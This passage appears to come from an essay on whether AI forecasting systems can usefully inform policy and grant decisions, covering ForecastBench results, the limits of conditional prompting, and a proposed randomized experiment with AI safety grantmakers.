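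This reply is convincing about the choice of questions and the cost, but less so about quality. An AI system's written reasons can look sensible even when its probability is wrong, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that the system understands the effects of a policy. *The copier line* reports that no forecaster on ForecastBench clearly beat the market prices it was shown, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. A minister's own question usually has no market price to start from.

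Someone who thinks forecasters underestimate AI progress might ask a system to assume fast progress before judging a policy. FRI's experts told Astral Codex Ten that telling the system to pretend to agree with people who expect fast progress doesn't work, because it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. Asking for a forecast conditional on superintelligence by 2030 might work better, but it relies on the skill that FRI found lacking.

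An experiment could show whether the forecasts are useful. Grantmakers in AI safety would be good participants because many already take forecasts seriously and they make many similar decisions. Each would record a provisional decision, and a random half would then see an AI forecast on a question they had written. If 5% of decisions normally change at this stage and 15% change after a forecast, the study would need about 140 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

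Forecasts can change decisions without improving them, so the funder could choose at random among applications it considers about equally good, and later compare the funded and rejected projects with forecasts of what the money would achieve. If AI forecasts changed many decisions and predicted the effects of funding better than the grantmakers did, the sceptics would have been wrong about the forecasts' practical value, at least for grants. If grantmakers read the forecasts but still did what they had planned, cheaper and better-chosen questions would not have solved the problem.
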